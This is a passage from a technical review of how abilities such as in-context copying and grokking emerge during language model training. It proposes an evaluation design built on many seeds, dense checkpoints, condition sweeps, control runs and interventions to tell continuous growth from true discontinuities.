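The training data can also determine the order in which a model learns. Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, trained a small transformer to predict how potions transform stones in a game. It first learned which eight of 108 possible stones were in play. It then learned to pick the right stone within the correct half of those eight before it learned which half contained the answer, though the reverse order would have been more natural.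 The researchers traced this to a feature of the stones that revealed which ones were neighbours.

### Growth, discontinuity or stage

Fast continuous growth best explains the onset of in-context learning. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, the prefix-matching score rose faster and reached a higher level when more training passages contained repeated pairs of tokens. Induction heads never formed when only 30% of passages contained them. If the rise were a switch between two fixed states, the amount of repetition should mainly affect whether and when it happened. The gradual growth of δ and β in Gibson and colleagues' theory also supports continuous growth.

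The best evidence for a discontinuity comes from another experiment by Gibson and colleagues. They limited the number of probability tables in the training data, so that a network could either memorise the tables or learn the general method with an induction head. At about 94 tables, 64 runs with different seeds split into two groups. Some formed an induction head early, and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. The researchers attribute the split to competition between two parts of the network, in which the part that predicts better gains influence and slows the other's learning. When they slowed one part or helped the other, the dividing point moved as they expected, which supports their explanation.

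This resembles divergence, the catastrophe flag in which learners that start almost alike end in different states. But the split appeared only near one particular amount of variety in an artificial dataset, and text is far more varied. None of these studies tested for hysteresis, although induction heads would suit such a test well. Aoyama and colleagues found that, with artificial text where 10% of tokens repeated an earlier one, heads formed if the next token also repeated at least 30% of the time, but not at 20% or less. Researchers could raise this percentage during a run until heads formed, then slowly lower it to see whether the heads survived below 20%.

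The case for a stage is mixed. Induction heads are a new mechanism, not a stronger version of an old one, and they improve predictions across many kinds of text. But the abilities that seem to depend on copying appear at different times, even though one mechanism may contribute to several of them. Baherwani and colleagues trained models on artificial sequences before ordinary text, using four seeds. The models tended to complete repeated words earlier, but they did not consistently continue numbered lists earlier, and none could copy a repeated string by step 5,000.

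The evidence against a measurement artifact is strong, because the change appears in the loss, the rank of the correct token and the attention heads. The evidence for continuous growth is fairly strong in small models, where researchers have closely spaced training snapshots, interventions and a theory whose predictions proved correct. It is much weaker for models with billions of parameters, because it depends on widely spaced snapshots and on the assumption that large models learn to copy the same way small ones do.

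## An evaluation design that could tell the explanations apart

Each experiment on in-context learning used only some of the available tests. A better design would apply all of them to the same ability in the same models. Researchers have tried most parts of this design separately, but none of the language model studies described so far combined them.

### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Measurement artifact | Fast continuous growth | Discontinuity | Stage |
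|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous score | The jump becomes gradual | A steep rise remains | A steep rise remains | Steep rises remain in several abilities |
| Reduced task demands | The jump disappears, if the demands caused it | The rise stays or moves to smaller models | The rise stays or moves to smaller models | The rises stay or move to smaller models |
| Dense checkpoints | Slow improvement throughout | A quick passage through levels at which a model could stay | A quick passage through levels at which no model stays | The same as for a discontinuity, in several abilities |
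| Many seeds | One group under a continuous score | Any split closes with longer training | Two groups remain near the threshold | Two groups remain, and they are the same runs for each ability |
| Sweeps in both directions | No gap between switching points once the sweep is slow | No gap once the sweep is slow | A gap remains however slow the sweep | A gap remains for several abilities |
| Several abilities at once | No common timing, unless the tests share a scoring rule | Common timing is possible but not required | One ability can switch alone | Several switch together, and groups of abilities come in a fixed order |

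A continuous score and a less demanding format can rule out a measurement artifact, but they can't show what kind of change the learner went through. Checkpoints, seeds and sweeps can distinguish fast growth from a discontinuity, but only a comparison of several abilities can provide evidence of a stage. The sweeps matter most because fast growth can't produce a gap that remains in a slow enough sweep.

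### Settling the criteria before training

With six tests and several abilities, researchers could nearly always find a result that favours their view, so they should publish their tasks, scores and criteria before training begins. Bi and colleagues did part of this for grokking by stating that their case for a true transition would have failed if the change had not sharpened with larger moduli, if its apparent location had kept drifting, or if the variation between runs had levelled off. Such criteria are more convincing when they are published before the results.

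Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, published criteria in advance for a study of whether one can predict when induction heads will form. Two of the criteria proved flawed. One defined success as half of a run's own highest score, so a single outlier late in training was enough to break it. The other judged forecasts only by whether they put the runs in the right order, which gave full credit to a rule that detected the jump after it had started. A small pilot study would help catch such mistakes.

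For copying from context, a suitable main score is the drop in loss between the first and second appearance of a random sequence. Howe counted the ability as present once this drop reached 2 at two consecutive tests. A drop of 2 means that the model makes the correct token about 7.4 times as probable as it did on the first appearance. Researchers could also report exact match to see how much the scoring rule matters. They could compare the results of explicitly asking the model to copy with those of reading its probabilities directly, as Hu and Frank did for other abilities.

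To look for a stage, researchers would need to test other abilities that might depend on copying, such as continuing a numbered list, and at least one that should not, such as making a verb agree with its subject. If verb agreement jumps at the same time as copying, the cause is probably something broader, such as a change in the learning rate.

### How many runs

Suppose 20% of runs succeed at some model size. Ten runs would all fail about 11% of the time (0.8 to the power 10), and a researcher would then wrongly conclude that models of that size can't learn the ability. Thirty runs would all fail only about 0.1% of the time. If the success rate is 5%, however, thirty runs would all fail about 21% of the time, and a researcher would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success.

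Measuring the success rate takes more runs than finding a single success. If 20% of runs succeed at one model size and 40% at the next, the two sizes could easily look the same with thirty runs at each, because chance typically moves the observed difference by about 12 percentage points. With a hundred runs at each, chance moves it by about 6 points.

A reasonable plan would be to train ten pilot runs at each of eight model sizes, find the range of sizes where some runs succeed and others fail, and then train a hundred new runs at each of three sizes within that range. Researchers should analyse the new runs separately, because they would have chosen the three sizes where the pilot runs happened to split, and including those runs would exaggerate the split.

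Some of the failed runs should continue for several times the usual length, in case they are merely late.

### Checkpoints around the change

Researchers don't know in advance when a model's score will rise, but they can locate the rise without saving every step of training. They can save widely spaced checkpoints, find the two between which the score rises, and repeat the training between them with the same data in the same order, this time saving every few steps.

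The repeated run has to match the original closely. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks identically except for one small disturbance. Changing a single weight early in training led the two networks to different solutions, but the same change later had little effect. Graphics processors can also introduce tiny differences, so researchers should check that the repeated run reproduces a later checkpoint from the original.

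Testing every checkpoint is also worthwhile. To save effort, Baherwani and colleagues found the onset of each ability by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of checkpoints that could contain it. This works only if a model that has gained an ability keeps it. They verified this for their prompts, but it isn't always true. In one Pythia model with 70 million parameters, Howe found that the highest prefix-matching score of any attention head fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training. Binary search would miss such reversals, much as monthly records missed them in infants learning to stand.

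Even a true discontinuity will produce some intermediate scores if the checkpoints are close enough, because training changes the weights in small steps. In the cusp model, too, the ball takes time to roll from one valley to the other. Intermediate scores are therefore evidence against a discontinuity only if a model could stay at them.

One test would be to continue training from the same mid-scoring checkpoint thirty times, with the data in a different order each time. If some copies went on to succeed while others fell back to a low score and stayed there, the checkpoint was probably near an unstable point between two stable states. If all thirty improved, growth might be continuous, or the low-scoring state might already have stopped being stable. Only a sweep that partly restores the earlier training conditions could distinguish these two cases.

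### Runs in which the ability cannot form

A warning sign that comes before every jump may also appear when no jump follows. To find out how often this happens, researchers need control runs in which the ability can't form. Howe's study is the best precedent for such controls, and it also used fixed criteria, many seeds and frequent tests.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Each token in this language largely determined which tokens were likely to follow it, and some sequences were repeated later in the same text. Another ten runs used the same language without the repetitions, so learning to copy wouldn't help the models predict the text. Five more used one-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads.

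The warning sign was a first-layer attention head that attends to the previous token, which an induction head needs. In all 30 ordinary runs, this head passed a fixed level before the model could copy, by a median of 975 steps. Copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so the warning came with about 15% of the wait remaining. Models that developed the head earlier also learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps.

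Howe set the forecast on 15 of the runs and tested it on the other 15. The 300-step forecast intervals contained the actual onset every time. Without the warning sign, an interval would have to be 1,750 steps wide to cover the onsets in all 30 runs, so the sign added a good deal of information about individual runs.

Howe then froze the rule and applied it to new runs. It was right in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and fewer repetitions, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. But changing the learning rate or the batch size could more than double the delay between the warning and the jump. Howe therefore replaced the fixed delay of 975 steps with a proportional rule, in which the jump comes at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the warning. This rule was right in all five runs at a new learning rate, but it is much less precise. For a warning at step 5,500, the forecast window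 is about 1,375 steps wide instead of 300.

The most useful control was a language designed to make the warning sign fail. In this language, the next token depended on the previous token as well as the current one, so a head that attended to the previous token was useful even without repetition. Howe trained ten models on a version in which copying couldn't develop, and the simple warning sign gave a false alarm in all ten. A combined rule, which also required a slight early improvement on repeated sequences, gave no false alarms in these runs. In ten runs where copying could develop, it gave a median of 1,900 steps' warning.

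The combined rule gave no false alarms in the 33 control runs, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. These runs are also a small sample of the ways a real model might develop the precursor of an ability without the ability itself.

Control runs would also help identify artifacts. If a benchmark score jumps in models that can't have the ability, they must be passing the test some other way. Howe didn't use the controls this way, but doing so would only require running the full set of tests on them.

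Howe worked alone, studied one ability, and used small models and artificial languages. Howe published the criteria in a personal public code repository, not with an independent registry. All 30 ordinary runs succeeded, so the main experiment can't show whether runs near a threshold split into two groups. Howe also didn't sweep any condition up and down within a run.

### Why a predictable jump may still be a discontinuity

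Howe's forecasts don't show that copying develops continuously, because a discontinuous jump can also be predictable. In the cusp model with a = 3, suppose b starts at −3 and rises by 0.1 a day. It reaches 2 on day 50, and the ball then jumps from its valley at −1 to the one at 2. Anyone who knows the equation can calculate the day of this discontinuous jump years in advance.

A continuous change can also be hard to predict. Air temperature passes through every intermediate value, but nobody can accurately predict what it will be at noon a month from now. Similarly, an ability might grow continuously in every training run but start growing at a time that depends on the random seed in a way nobody understands.

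Howe's result therefore bears mainly on Wei and colleagues' definition of an emergent ability, which requires that the ability be unpredictable. It does so only indirectly, because Howe predicted the next part of a run from its earlier part, while Wei and colleagues were concerned with predicting the abilities of large models from those of small ones.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues trained Pythia models on web text mixed with invented biographies and tested whether the models could recall facts such as a person's birthplace. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% or less of the data, but about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. The change also appeared in the loss, so the scoring rule didn't create it.

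Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model lowers its overall loss more by learning about the web text than by memorising rare biographies, until the biographies are common enough or the model is large enough to make them worth storing. From this, they derived that the threshold share follows a power law in model size, and their experiments supported it. The jump is therefore both abrupt and predictable. It is unclear whether it is also a discontinuity, because they tested no share between 30% and 40% in the larger model, and recall in a smaller model rose more steadily once the share was above 30%.

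### Acting on the mechanism

A measure can predict a jump without causing it. In grokking experiments, Howe found that the size of a network's weights predicted the jump in ordinary runs, but not when an intervention controlled the weights directly. The design therefore has to include experiments that change the suspected mechanism.

Baherwani and colleagues have done the first part of this by supplying an earlier checkpoint with the attention patterns it had yet to learn. Researchers could also prevent the mechanism from forming, then lift the block at different times. Suppose copying normally appears at about step 6,500, and researchers stop any head from attending to the previous token until step 10,000. If copying appears several thousand steps after the block is lifted, the model had to build the mechanism from the beginning. If it appears almost at once, only attention to the previous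 token was missing. If it appears at about step 6,500 despite the block, the model has another way to copy.

The same intervention would test for a stage. If one mechanism reorganizes several abilities, blocking it should delay all of them without affecting verb agreement, and restoring it should bring them back at about the same time. Abilities that return thousands of training steps apart may share a component, but they don't form a stage in any strong sense.

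### Raising and lowering a condition

A model's size stays fixed within a training run, so researchers would have to sweep other conditions instead. A lasting gap between the two switching points would mean something different for each condition.

| Condition | Closest existing experiment | What a lasting gap would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share or amount of relevant training data | Networks that learned a general rule lost it after further training on fewer examples | What the model has learned depends on its history |
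| Strength of regularization | Small linear networks reached different states at the same setting | The network can settle into two solutions under the same conditions |
| Difficulty of successive prompts | Schapiro and McClelland's network showed hysteresis within a test session | Earlier answers influence later ones, which says little about how the ability developed |

An evaluator would raise the condition in small increments, wait after each one for the score to settle, lower the condition in the same way, and then repeat everything more slowly. For example, if a model responds to any change 2,000 training steps late, and the share of repeated text changes by one percentage point every 1,000 steps, the model will switch two points too late in each direction. This creates a gap of four points even if the model has only one stable state. At a quarter of the speed, the gap shrinks to one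 point. If the model has two stable states when the share is between 20% and 30%, the gap will be 14 points at the original speed and 11 at the slower one, and it will approach 10 instead of zero as the speed falls further.

The learning rate has to stay constant during a sweep. Developers usually lower it as training goes on, but that would make the model respond more slowly on the way down than on the way up, which would distort the comparison.

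Regularization is a good test of the procedure because theory predicts the right answer in simple networks. In the linear network with three layers of weights that Ersoy and Wiesner (2025) analyze in *Geometry of Learning*, a useful feature has a strength of 0.8 when there is no penalty on the weights. As the penalty rises, the strength falls to 0.2 and then drops to zero at a penalty of about 0.35. Under their formula, the strength stays at zero when the penalty falls again, unless random disturbances push the network over the barrier. They report that the corresponding change is continuous in networks with a single hidden layer. A sound procedure should therefore find hysteresis in the deeper network and none in the shallower one. If it finds hysteresis in both, the sweep is too fast.

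In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) ran something like the downward half of a sweep for grokking. They trained small transformers on every equation in a modular addition table, then continued training on only some of them. When they kept fewer than a certain number of equations, accuracy on the rest fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. They call this ungrokking, and predicted it from the idea that memorising a small enough set takes smaller weights than the general algorithm does.

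The upward half is much harder. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random weights on 1,500 to 2,050 equations each, slightly more than their estimate of the threshold. Many stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data, and at least six were still there when training ended. If those scores are stable, they are evidence against a clean switch between two states. But Varma and colleagues suspect that many of these networks would have improved with more training.

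Their theory also suggests that a network with unlimited time would switch at about the same number of equations in both directions. In practice, learning the general rule takes enormously longer near the threshold, so an ordinary sweep would show a wide gap between the two directions because of this delay alone. Gu and colleagues had the same problem with biographies. When they cut the biographies' share of the training data from 30% to 25%, a small model needed far more extra training than a power law predicted.

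When learning is this slow, a better test would be to compare models trained under the same final condition from different starting points. One copy of a model could train from the start on data containing 20% biographies, while another could first learn the facts at 50% before the share dropped to 20%. If the second copy eventually forgot nearly everything, there would be one stable state. If it still remembered the facts after several times as much training as forgetting normally takes, there would probably be two. Gu and colleagues' theory suggests it would forget, because the theory assumes that a sufficiently trained model always makes the best use of its capacity, whatever it learned before.

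*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) compared two training histories for Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Both taught the model to prefer some answers over others, and a setting called β controlled the balance between those preferences and the model's original behaviour. One group of runs trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. The other trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 at β = 0.01. Although both groups ended at the same β, the average score on three logic questions was 0.29 in the first group and −0.12 in the second, where a positive score means that the model favoured the right answers.

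Pollanen calls this hysteresis, but the second group also had twice as much training. Running 400 steps at 0.01 would show how much of the difference came from the extra training. The comparison also used only five seeds, went in only one direction and ended too early to show whether the two groups would converge. It does show that this kind of test is practical in a fairly large model, at least during the short training that follows pretraining.

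### What it would cost

The main objection to this design is that thirty runs take thirty times as much compute as one. For small models, the total is manageable. Each of Zhao and colleagues' addition runs took at most six hours on a single A100, a graphics processor common in data centres. At that rate, the 80 pilot runs and 300 main runs would take up to 2,280 hours, or about 12 days on eight processors. Howe ran an entire study, including 118 language model runs, on one consumer graphics card. Slow sweeps would add considerably to the cost, but a university laboratory could still afford it.

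Repeating pretraining thirty times is infeasible for the largest models, but developers can't assume that chance stops mattering at that scale. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured how much the predictions of similar models differ. Its results imply that this disagreement falls by only about 17–37% for each tenfold increase in model size. The measurement is an average over ordinary text, so it doesn't show how often large models differ on a particular ability, but it gives no reason to treat a single run as typical.

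Using public collections of training runs avoids the cost of pretraining. Van der Wal and colleagues compared 50 Pythia runs, each with 154 public checkpoints. They also list ten GPT-2 runs, split between two model sizes, with 600 checkpoints each, and ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model whose checkpoints are not public. These collections can show whether the timing of an ability depends on the seed. But the largest model in the Pythia runs has only 410 million parameters, ten runs can easily miss a rare success, and none of the runs was designed to prevent an ability from forming.

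The spacing of the checkpoints can matter as much as the number of runs. Howe argued that public models can't test forecasts for individual runs because there is only one run of each kind. The ten-seed collection is an exception, but it would have helped little. In the Pythia models Howe examined, copying appeared between steps 512 and 1,000, and the collection has no checkpoints between those steps, so all ten seeds might seem to change at the same time even if they didn't.

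Another substitute is branching, in which developers save one partly trained model and continue training it many times with different data orders, so they run the early part of training only once. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the later the copies separate, the less their predictions differ, following a power law. Branching therefore can't rule out variation that arises before the copies separate. If all thirty copies succeed, the saved model may already have been bound to succeed, and a model trained from a different seed might have failed.

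That limitation can help show when a model's outcome was determined. If only 20% of independent runs succeed, but half the copies of one model succeed when branched at step 1,000 and all succeed when branched at step 5,000, its outcome was largely determined between those steps. Larger disturbances at the branching point could also make the copies more varied. Kwok and colleagues found that even networks unaffected by ordinary training noise diverged when the disturbance was big enough. However, those networks reached similar performance after diverging, so different weights don't necessarily mean different abilities.

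Zhao and colleagues reset some layers of Qwen models, a method called partial reinitialization. It takes little enough compute that researchers could make many copies of a fairly large model, but the copies are not independent, and they may not show how a model first acquires an ability.

Researchers could test how reliable branching and reinitialization are by comparing each with independent runs on small models, where many such runs are feasible. If 20% of independent runs succeed but 90% of branches or reinitialized copies do, the shortcut overestimates the success rate even on small models. If the rates agree across several abilities and model sizes, the shortcut is more credible for larger models, though the rates could still diverge above the largest size tested.
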